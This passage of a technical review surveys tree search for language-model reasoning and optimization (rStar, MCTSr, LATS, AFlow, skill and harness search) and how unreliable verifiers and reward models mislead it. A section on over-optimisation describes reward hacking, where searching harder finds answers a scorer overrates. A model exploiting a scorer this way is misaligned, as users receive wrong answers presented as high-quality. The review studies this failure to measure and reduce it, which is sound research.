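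A second model then checks the finished traces. It sees the opening part of a trace, between 20% and 80% of the steps, and completes the rest. If it reaches the same answer, the trace stays in the running, and rStar picks the one with the best score among those that remain. The second model was Phi3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. These are the GSM8K results, in per cent:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Phi3-mini |
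|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 12.5 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Majority vote over 128 chains | 23.1 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 13.0 | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| RAP | 24.3 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| rStar's tree with a majority vote | 27.2 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| rStar with the second model | **63.9** | **91.1** | **90.7** |

The most striking result is LLaMA2-7B's rise from 12.5% to 63.9%, but most of that gain came from the second model, Phi3-mini. Qi and colleagues describe the two models as similar in ability, but Phi3-mini is much stronger. It scores 83.5% on GSM8K unaided, so anyone who had both models would have gotten better results from Phi3-mini alone.

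When both methods chose answers by majority vote, the tree added between 1.8 and 4.2 points. The number of model calls was of the same order, with about 167 per question for rStar on LLaMA2-7B and 128 for the plain vote. Qi and colleagues also applied the second model's check to 128 independent chains from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which gave 90.0%, compared with 91.1% for the full system. On these problems, choosing well among answers mattered more than using a tree to produce them.

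Tree of Thoughts did worse than a single chain of thought with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Phi3-mini. It relies on the model's immediate judgements of steps, which worked well with GPT-4, but a small model's judgements can steer the search away from good steps.

### MCTSr: rewriting whole answers

*Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes MCTSr, a tree search in which every node holds a complete answer. The root is the model's first attempt or a deliberate non-answer such as "I don't know". In each round, the program picks an answer, and the model criticises it and then rewrites it in response. PromptAgent improves prompts in much the same way, but its criticism starts from errors the program has already identified with an answer key, whereas in MCTSr the model has to find the errors itself.

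The model also scores each draft from −100 to 100. Left alone, it gave most drafts similar scores, so the prompt demands harshness and the program reduces any score above 95. The program collects several scores for each draft and sets

Q = ½ × (lowest score + mean score)

A draft with scores of 40, 60 and 80 has a Q of 50, so a draft that sometimes looks bad loses value. The backup then combines a draft's own quality with the best rewrite made from it:

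new Q = ½ × (Q + highest Q among its children)

If the best rewrite of that draft has a Q of 70, the draft rises to 60.

Selection also differs from textbook MCTS. The program applies UCT to all open drafts at once instead of walking down from the root, because improving a draft doesn't require its history. A draft closes once it has a set number of rewrites and one of them beats it.

With Llama 3 8B as the model, Zhang and colleagues reported these percentages of problems solved in 2024. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder American contest:

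| Test | One attempt | One rewrite | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 87.0 | 93.0 | **96.7** |
| MATH | 24.4 | 35.7 | 47.1 | **58.2** |
| AIME | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.5 | **11.8** |

The title's comparison with GPT-4 holds on some tests but not on others. MCTSr scored 49.4% on Math Odyssey, a newer set of olympiad-style problems, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. On MATH, GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.4%, well ahead of MCTSr.

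These gains are hard to interpret because both baselines used far less computation. Eight rounds require eight criticisms, eight rewrites and at least sixteen scores, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare the method with a vote over the same number of independent answers. They are also vague about how the program chooses its final answer, saying it can depend on Q "or other conditions". If they counted a problem as solved whenever any draft was right, the percentages would rise with every round even if the model's scores were useless.

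### LATS: acting and seeing what happens

RAP relies on the model to predict what a step will do. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools or takes actions, can often take the step and see what happens. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, a method that makes use of this difference. Each node holds the task, the actions so far and what each action returned, such as a search result, a web page or a failed test.

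LATS selects a node with UCT and has the model propose five actions, which the agent carries out. The model scores each new node after seeing the result, and the program combines this score with how often the model proposed the same action. The simulation follows the highest-scoring actions until the task ends, and the backup updates a running average of the final rewards at every node on the path. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which is added to the prompts for later attempts. Unlike an average reward, this account can help the model avoid the same mistake in other branches.

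The main test of LATS used GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. With up to 50 attempts per question, LATS answered 63% correctly. ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions in a single run, answered 32%. Taking the best of 50 ReAct runs gave 38%, and even 250 runs gave only 42%, so extra attempts alone don't explain LATS's gain. When Zhou and colleagues replaced MCTS with a depth-first search that pruned low-scoring branches, accuracy fell to 42%. Removing the written reflections from LATS lowered accuracy by only five points.

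However, every method received feedback from the test environment on whether its answer was right, so these results show only how well LATS uses reliable feedback.

Programming is closer to practical use because a program can be run. In these experiments, each node was a complete Python program, scored by the share of model-written tests it passed. After eight rounds of five programs, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Reflexion, which repeatedly revises one answer without a tree, solved 68.1%. With GPT-4, tree search solved 92.7% and Reflexion 91.0%, a difference of about three problems.

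On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LATS with 30 attempts scored an average of 75.9 for matching the customer's requirements, compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 ReAct runs. The share of purchases that met every requirement rose only from 32% to 38%, or three more out of 50.

To try a second branch, the agent has to return to the point where the branches split. This is easy with text or a simulated shop, but an agent can't undo sending an email or making a real payment. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation it requires.

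### When to back up the average and when the maximum

rStar and LATS back up averages, RAP uses the best path, and MCTSr goes halfway. The choice depends mostly on how far the scores can be trusted.

The argument for scoring a step by its best continuation, rather than by the average, is that reasoning has no opponent. In Go, a move with one brilliant continuation is worth little if the other player can avoid it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that MCTS for language models is a single-agent search. Nobody is trying to block the good path. Suppose that one step has ten continuations, of which one scores 1 and nine score 0, while another step has ten that all score 0.3. The second step has the higher average, but if a score of 1 means that a program passed a thorough set of tests, the first step has already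 led to a solution.

If the scores are a model's estimates, a single score of 1 may be due to chance. The maximum is then likely to be too high, as it was in Coulom's tests on Go, whereas a step gets a high average only if it scores well repeatedly.

The configurations that Wei and colleagues list by task broadly follow this logic. They use averages or sums for mathematics and logic, where estimated values guide the search, and the maximum for code, where tests give a reliable pass or fail. For answers assembled from retrieved documents, they use the minimum, because a chain of facts is only as reliable as its least reliable fact.

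In the Game of 24 example, using the maximum score would have wasted a round. After A's failed rollout, its highest score would still have been the initial estimate of 0.80. Its UCT value would have been 1.17, just above B's 1.12, so the search would have tried A again before A's exploration bonus shrank enough for B to overtake it. This happens because an estimate is being compared with a checked result. If the program discarded the initial estimate as soon as it had a real score, A's maximum would drop to 0 and the search would move to B at once.

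## What scores guide the search, and how can they mislead it?

The scores that guide a search vary widely in reliability. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that language models judging answers to competition mathematics problems accepted about half of the wrong ones.

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is correct. Accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, because a search can make up for a rejection by drawing more answers. But rejecting right answers matters a lot when there is only one answer to judge. When Iyengar used a model's ratings to filter single attempts at fixing software bugs, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

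### Exact checks

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a search can keep generating attempts until one passes. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is nearly as reliable, but a known answer is rarely available outside prompt search.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Running them usually takes far less compute than generating the program. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

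Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often this happens in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short problems also used to evaluate LATS, and ran them on a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong. For some models, even the programs that passed were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o by trying again, however many attempts it gets, because some of its wrong programs also pass the original tests.

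Iyengar gives a formula for this ceiling. If a system makes N attempts at a problem and picks at random among those the verifier accepts, then

chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and the tests accept all of its correct programs and 10% of its wrong ones. Then a is 0.20 and s is 0.28. After ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one program is correct but only a 69% chance of picking a correct one. With more attempts, the first figure approaches 100%, while the second never gets past a/s, which is 71%.

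Tests that catch one model's mistakes may miss another's. In Iyengar's data, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' findings because strong models write few wrong programs. If a strong model writes 90 correct programs out of 100 and three of the ten wrong ones pass, three of its 93 passing programs are wrong, or about 3%. If a weak model writes ten correct programs out of 100 and two of the 90 wrong ones pass, two of its 12 passing programs are wrong, or about 17%.

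A wrong program that passes the tests can also be worse than no program. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each such program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong.

### Accuracy on a labelled sample

In prompt search, the check on each answer may be exact, but the labelled sample is only a small part of what the prompt will face in use. Testing 50 prompts on 100 examples takes 5,000 model calls, and the scores are still noisy. The typical size of the error due to chance, called the standard error, is

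√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the prompt's true accuracy and n is the number of examples. For a true accuracy of 0.70 and 100 examples, this is about 0.046, so a prompt can easily score 0.65 or 0.75 by luck.

Picking the prompt with the highest score favours prompts that scored well by luck. Suppose a search produces 50 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 0.70. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or about 0.80. The search appears to have gained ten points, even though all the prompts are equally accurate. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates.

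The same noise hides small improvements. If one of the 50 prompts has a true accuracy of 0.73 and the rest have 0.70, the better prompt gets the top score only about 7% of the time. In a tree search, noise also affects where the search goes next, because a prompt that scores above its true accuracy by luck gets more visits.

The bias is usually smaller than this because the search tests every prompt on the same examples. If the sample contains many easy complaints, all the scores rise together, which gives no prompt an advantage. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts inflates the winner's score. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is 0.8, the bias shrinks to √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, of its size, and the winner appears to score about 0.75. The shared error still affects that score, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

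A separate test set removes the bias because its examples played no part in choosing the winner. In this example, the winning prompt would average 0.70 on the test set. But the bias returns if someone tests ten finished prompts on that set and reports the best result. Scoring prompts on more examples during the search also reduces the bias, although halving the standard error takes four times as many.

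### Outcome and process reward models

When there is no exact check, a developer can train a model to predict whether an answer is correct. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step, so it can give a step a low score before the language model writes the next one. Developers usually train both to distinguish correct examples from incorrect ones, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

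Training an outcome model requires only answers marked right or wrong. A process model needs a label for every step, either from people, which is expensive, or from automatic methods such as checking which steps tend to lead to right answers. Once trained, such a reward model reads a solution and returns a number, which takes less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found it the more practical choice on realistic budgets.

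*UniScale* (2026) reports that one such scorer, tested on 105,840 answers, gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. Some of that success may come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help a search choose between answers to the same question. For a model that rated software fixes, Iyengar found that the equivalent figure fell from 79% to 75% when both fixes were for the same bug.

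Scores for unfinished reasoning are even less reliable. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared a process reward model's scores with whether the final answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problems unlike those in the model's training data. Tree search saves the most work when it drops bad lines of reasoning early, but this model's scores were least predictive at that stage.

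### Agreement among samples and model judges

rStar scores an answer by how often it appears among a model's samples, which requires no training or answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this works when the answer is unique and many lines of reasoning lead to it. The method suits numerical answers better than essays or programs, which rarely match word for word.

Majority voting fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually gave at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 competition problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Unlike a vote, a good reward model could in principle pick out a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples.

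The most flexible option is to have a language model judge the work, since it can score almost anything, including answers to open questions. Some methods, such as the prompt-search system SPO, only ask it which of two outputs is better. But a judge that reasons about an answer can use as much compute as generating another one, and models miss some of the same errors. Iyengar looked at eight judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

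A model that judges its own steps may also lack the knowledge to do so. Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* that if a model doesn't know enough about a subject to solve a problem, it may not know enough to score an attempt either. Self-checking can still work well with a strong model. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that when a Gemini model verified its own answers, its verification became more accurate as it sampled more of them.

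### A weighted mixture

Many systems combine several of these scores. AlphaLLM, one of the tree-search systems in the survey by Wei and colleagues, gives each node the value

Q = β₁ × V + β₂ × R(process) + β₃ × R(outcome)

V is a trained estimate of how well the trace will turn out, R(process) scores its steps, R(outcome) scores its result, and the three β are weights.

Suppose trace A has scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, in that order, because its steps look sound but its result looks doubtful. Trace B has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, B leads by 0.64 to 0.62. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, A leads by 0.74 to 0.62. The weights can determine which branch the search follows, and choosing them well requires labelled problems. A combined score is also more reliable than its component scores only if their errors differ.

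### How accurate a score must be before a tree helps

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this by building a scorer whose accuracy they could set. The scorer computed a program's true score from the correct answer. It returned that score with a chosen probability and otherwise returned one minus the score, so 0.9 became 0.1.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the scores. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, wrote database queries for tasks from two collections, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs to solve grade-school word problems. Re-ranking, a form of best-of-N, drew five complete programs and kept the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revised a program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built the program one clause or line at a time, completed each partial program several times and scored the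 results.

When the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to beat them. Tree search was also at least ten to twenty times slower.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the artificial scorer with real models. These are the percentages of queries that were correct:

| Scorer | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree search |
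|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 reading the query | 58.3 | 56.2 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 also shown what the query returns | 67.0 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Without any search, CodeLlama got 62.3% right on Spider and 16.0% on Bird. Tree search and re-ranking both did worse than this on Spider when the scorer, GPT-3.5, could only read the query. Tree search had a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking only on Spider with a perfect scorer.

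The 90% threshold partly reflects the design of this tree search. The search scored each step by its best completion and always continued from the highest-scoring partial program, with no bonus for rarely tried branches, so one inflated score could determine where it went. A search that averages its scores and keeps exploring should tolerate more scoring errors, at least if they are random.

MCTS still did no better than simpler methods in later tests with trained reward models and more forgiving searches. Cinquin and colleagues ran several methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family and its matching process reward model. Best-of-N with eight answers averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, although the tree searches generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight answers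 was right 79.8% of the time, so the model sometimes found a correct solution that the scorer failed to rank first. The worst result, 46.0%, came from a search that always continued from the partial solution with the highest score. MCTS in this test used only the scores of finished solutions.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that beam search guided by a process reward model beat independent sampling only when the budget was small. With a single path per problem, the guided search solved over 20 percentage points more grade-school problems. By 16 paths it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind on these problems and nearly 30 behind on the harder MATH set. The comparison favours independent sampling because it counted a problem as solved if any of the final answers was right, whereas a real user has to pick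 one. But it shows that the scorer caused the search to discard good work. With a second type of scorer, between 77% and 89% of failed searches had found a usable partial solution and then dropped it.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, changed only the scorer between searches. They ran beam searches of width one to four with three small models on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, the widest search lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and made no difference for Qwen. With a process reward model, the widest search raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. This is better evidence for guided search than the other tests provide, but the baseline was a single sample, which used far less computation.

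### When more search makes the answer worse

Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by selection bias. They assume that one candidate is right and all the others are wrong, and derive a maximum useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Δ is the true difference in quality between the right candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the typical size of the scorer's errors. The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

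This limit is pessimistic because it assumes a single right candidate, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. In most searches, drawing more candidates also produces more right ones. If the scorer's errors are purely random and equally large for right and wrong answers, a bigger pool inflates the winner's score but doesn't make the winner worse. True quality falls only if wrong answers are especially common among the very highest scores.

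This can easily happen with a scorer that is good on the whole. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a reward model ranks them above nearly all the wrong ones. But 1% of the answers are wrong in a way that appeals to the reward model, perhaps because they are long and confident, and these get the highest scores of all. Best-of-N then picks a right answer whenever the pool contains at least one right answer and none of these:

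| Answers drawn | Chance of picking a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 100 | 37% |

Past some point, searching harder for a high score finds answers that the scorer overrates instead of better answers, even though the top answer's score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-N accuracy on grade-school problems rises and then falls as N grows. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave between 2 and 48 answers to each exam question, across many subjects. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the reward kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives assumptions under which such a turning point is inevitable.

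Adding rollouts to MCTS can also lower accuracy, though the scorer isn't always the main cause. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B and a value network on grade-school problems and on the Game of 24. They then gave the search larger budgets by increasing the width, depth and number of simulations. One version used the PUCT rule from AlphaGo's successors, and the other used a rule called Sequential Halving to choose each step. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

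| Task and selection rule | Small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems, PUCT | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| Grade-school problems, Sequential Halving | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24, PUCT | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game of 24, Sequential Halving | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The 1.4-point drop on the Game of 24 is about as large as the variation between settings, so the grade-school result is the stronger evidence. Because both versions used the same language model and value network, the scores alone can't explain the decline. In the failed searches, PUCT gave most of its visits to a few options and then chose the most visited one.

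Sequential Halving prevents this by guaranteeing every option some trials. With eight possible next steps and 24 simulations, it tries each step once and drops the worst four. It then tries the remaining four twice each, drops the worst two, and tries the last two four times each. When Ugadiarov and colleagues removed Sequential Halving from their system, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 4.7 points.

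### Remedies

**Exact constraints** gave the largest improvements in these studies. Chen and colleagues sampled CodeLlama's misjudgements on Bird and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that would not run. When they added a rule that scored any such query zero, the share of pairs in which CodeLlama preferred the correct query rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 79%. Also showing it the query's results raised the share only to 80%. With both changes, tree search's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 22.7%. On the word problems, the rule raised CodeLlama's accuracy as a judge by only two points, because most of the wrong programs ran without errors.

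*T1* (2025) proves that, in a simple case with two possible answers, a scorer that rejects more wrong answers always makes best-of-N more accurate. It is hard to find a rule that rejects wrong answers without rejecting right ones.

**Repeated scoring** removes random errors but can reinforce errors the judges share. Iyengar replaced one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, it changed the result by at most 0.3 points. Most of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers there, so the majority accepted slightly more of them than a single judge did. Each verdict took as much compute as a new answer, so always using nine was a poor choice on both sets, even though the extra verdicts helped on GPQA.

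A search can also decide as it runs how many times to repeat a score. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that keeps re-scoring the leaves of a tree until it can determine, with a chosen error rate, whether the root's value is above a threshold. The paper proves that the rule needs close to the smallest possible number of scores when the required error rate is very low. But the proof assumes that each score is an independent draw around the true value, and a judge that scores an answer wrongly once tends to make the same mistake again. The paper does not test the rule on language models.

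**Ensembles** combine scorers that may have different weaknesses. Weaver merges the scores of many reward models and model judges. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, worse than using a single verdict from one judge.

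**Cautious scores** count uncertainty against an answer. A larger pool of candidate answers contains more unusual ones, and a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. Some methods therefore favour more typical answers, at the risk of passing over a correct but unusual one. MCTSr averages a draft's lowest score with its mean, which is a simple form of caution.

**Early stopping** limits how far a search can exploit a bad score, and it saves money. On competition programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first program to pass the public tests achieved about the same success rate as using the whole budget and cost 5% to 25% less. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The public tests still limit the success rate, because the first program to pass them may be wrong.

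A reward model gives no clear point at which to stop, so the user first has to find the turning point on labelled problems. Iyengar tested a method that uses a small labelled trial to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new problems, it came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The trial needs repeating whenever the model changes. With 16 of 19 reward models, a stronger model's wrong answers cleared a fixed pass mark more often than a weaker model's did, but the difference disappeared once he reset the pass mark for each model.

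## Can the same search improve workflows, skills and whole agents?

Prompt search can improve the instruction that sorts complaints, but it can't add a step that the system lacks. The company might also want the system to look up the customer's order, draft a reply and have a second model call check it. The order of these steps, the tools and the stopping rule all affect the result. A language model can rewrite all of them because they are text or code. Researchers have therefore applied tree search to increasingly large objects: a sequence of prompts, a workflow written as code, a folder of instructions and scripts, and the whole program around the model.

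Larger candidates take more model calls to test. A sorting prompt needs one call per example, while an agent may need dozens for a single task. Searches over the largest candidates therefore try very few of them, and some leave out the parts of MCTS that depend on many trials.

### A sequence of prompts

*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) describes MCTS-OPS, which writes programs to solve numerical problems stated in words. A typical problem is to find the lowest total power at which two phones can both send a clear enough signal to a base station.

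A model first splits the problem description into sentences about the background, the goal and the constraints. For each sentence, it writes a prompt for generating the matching piece of code. Each node holds one prompt, so a full path through the tree contains a prompt for every part of the problem. The model writes each piece of code with the earlier pieces in its context.

The system then runs the finished program. A crash scores −1. A model scores any other run from 0 to 10, based on whether the program meets the constraints and how close it comes to the best answer. The backup passes this score to every prompt on the path, and UCT guides the next round, with 20 rounds in total. If the score is low, the model can try to repair the code. This is close to textbook MCTS, because an early prompt, like an early move in Go, can be judged only at the end. Although the nodes hold prompts, this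 is a form of trace search, because the search starts from scratch for each problem.

On 50 hard problems, MCTS-OPS produced a working program 70% of the time, compared with 18% for repeated revision of a single program and 0% for one attempt by GPT-4. But the tree search used about 172,000 tokens per problem, while repeated revision used 4,400. Removing the tree lowered the success rate to 36%, and removing the repair step instead lowered it to 28%, so repairing broken code mattered at least as much as searching over prompts.

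Few of the working programs found the best answer; the original paper reports that they did so on 10% of the hard problems. In a later version, Yu and colleagues report 66% for the same test, with an average score of 6.75. The 10% figure is safer, because that average is slightly higher than the scoring scale allows. If 30% of programs score −1 and the rest score a perfect 10, the average is 6.70.

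The later version also has results for GPT-5 on NLP4LP, a collection of similar word problems. A single attempt found the best answer 76.0% of the time. Repeated revision reached 78.1%, as did a less compute-intensive form of the tree search that reuses plans from earlier problems. Given three tries at each of 100 problems, the full search solved 82 at least once and the plain model solved 78, but the search used almost five times as many tokens. GPT-5 needed much less help with this kind of problem than the older models did.

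### A workflow written as code

A workflow is a program that calls a model several times according to a fixed plan, which may include branches and loops. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for one workflow to serve a whole class of problems. Each node in its tree holds a complete workflow, so the system can test every node directly.

The search changes the prompts and the code that connects them, but not the model or its settings. AFlow supplies ready-made building blocks to speed up the search. One generates several answers and picks the most consistent, another writes and runs Python, and a third runs a program against a test and asks the model to fix any failure.

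Each round begins by drawing a parent at random from a shortlist of the best few workflows and the blank one that started the search. The chance of drawing workflow i is

P(i) = λ / n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the length of the shortlist, sᵢ is the workflow's score and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, and the second favours high scores. Keeping the blank workflow on the list lets the search start again at any time.

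The main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, while the appendix swaps them. The units of the scores matter even more. Suppose one workflow leads another by 6.4 percentage points and α is 0.4. If the scores are fractions, the second term gives the leader only 3% more weight, so the draw is almost uniform. If they are percentages, the leader gets about 13 times the other's weight.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes one change to the chosen workflow. The model receives the earlier changes to that workflow, whether each one raised or lowered the score, and a log of wrong answers. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems, averages the results and stores the edit and its outcome with the parent workflow. Zhang and colleagues call this last phase backpropagation, although it doesn't change the parent's score.

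On a set of hard competition problems from MATH, the blank workflow scored 0.487 in validation. Adding a step that writes and runs Python raised the score to 0.524. Drawing several solutions and choosing the most consistent gave 0.528, and adding a more detailed worked solution gave 0.551, the highest score in the run.

The log of this run also shows that the stored experience can be noisy. Claude proposed the second of these edits three times for the same parent, in the same words, and the resulting workflows scored 0.528, 0.524 and 0.472. That spread is nearly as large as the whole gain from the search. The code may have differed between the three versions, but in later rounds the optimiser is given mainly the description and the score, so one bad result could make it less likely to reuse a good idea. At least three other candidates scored zero, probably because their code didn't run.

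In 2024, AFlow searched for workflows for up to 20 rounds, using GPT-4o-mini to run them. Its workflows averaged 80.3 on six tests of question answering, coding and mathematics. The best hand-designed method, a vote over five chains of thought, averaged 76.0, and asking the model directly averaged 72.8. ADAS, an earlier automatic method, averaged 67.2. AFlow therefore led the vote by 4.3 points and ADAS by 13.1, which the paper reports as relative gains of 5.7% and 19.5%.

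The largest gain was on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where AFlow scored 83.4 and voting scored 73.6. AFlow's best workflow for MBPP writes three programs, picks one, runs it on a test and repairs it if it fails. The test is the first of the problem's own test cases, and voting doesn't use it. Running Python gave AFlow a similar advantage on MATH. On grade-school word problems, which GPT-4o-mini already did well, AFlow scored 93.5 and voting scored 92.7. So some of AFlow's lead came from giving the model tools, which a person could have done by hand.

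The workflows transferred fairly well to other models. On HumanEval, the workflow found with GPT-4o-mini scored 93.9 when DeepSeek-V2.5 ran it, the same as GPT-4o scored with a single answer, at under 5% of the running cost. A workflow found with DeepSeek scored 90.8 when GPT-4o-mini ran it, compared with 94.7 for the workflow found with GPT-4o-mini itself.

### A package of skills

An agent skill is a folder that an agent opens when it meets a certain kind of task. It has a main file of instructions and may contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads the extra files only if it needs them, so where advice is placed can matter as much as how it is worded.

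Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, optimize a skill's structure and content in separate loops. An outer tree search changes the structure, for example by adding a section or moving text between files. An inner loop then rewrites the content to suit the new structure. The method scores the finished skill on a set of test questions, and the outer search backs up the score along the path to the root, updating visit counts and averages as in ordinary MCTS.

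The inner loop is cautious about small gains. When it compares several rewrites, it calculates

lower bound = mean gain − t × s / √k

where s is the spread of the gains, k is the number of rewrites and t sets the degree of caution. It prefers rewrites whose lower bound is at least zero. Four rewrites with an average gain of 0.02 and a spread of 0.04 would fail this test for any t above 1.

The experiment was very small. The skill was for answering multiple-choice questions about operations research, such as identifying the quantity to be decided in a scheduling problem. One search ran for up to three rounds and another for up to six, and both reached 0.943 on the questions used to guide them. On a second set of questions, the longer search's skill scored 0.886 and the shorter search's scored 0.857, so Huang and colleagues chose the longer search's. On the final test, that skill scored 0.9375,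 compared with 0.90625 for the original skill.

The whole run used 120 questions, and these fractions fit a final test of 32, which would mean the number of right answers rose from 29 to 30. The choice between the two searches also rested on one question, since one got 31 out of 35 right and the other got 30. The edits look sensible. The search moved advice about question types from a reference file into the main instructions and added a checklist for telling the types apart. But the experiment can't show that tree search found these edits more reliably than a few independent rewrites would have.

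*SkillVine* (2026) searches over a still larger object, an entire library of skills. Each node is a snapshot of the library, and each branch leads to a revised version.

### HarnessFlow: editing the whole program around the model

A harness is the program around a model that manages its context, memory, tools and stopping rule. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for coding. AFlow changes only the plan of model calls and leaves most of these mechanisms alone. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent edit all of them at once. This helps because the parts depend on each other. For instance, a new checking step may need extra information in memory and a different stopping rule.

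Each node holds a complete, runnable codebase, with its validation score and records of what happened on each task. To choose which harness to edit next, HarnessFlow takes the five with the highest scores and draws one at random. The chance of drawing harness i is

P(i) = 0.65 × exp(qᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(qⱼ / τ) + 0.35 × (1 / (1 + dᵢ)) / Σ (1 / (1 + dⱼ))

Here qᵢ is its validation score and dᵢ is the number of harnesses already made directly from it. The first part favours high scores and the second favours harnesses with few children. The value τ is about one standard error of the scores, so a lead smaller than the usual noise has little effect.

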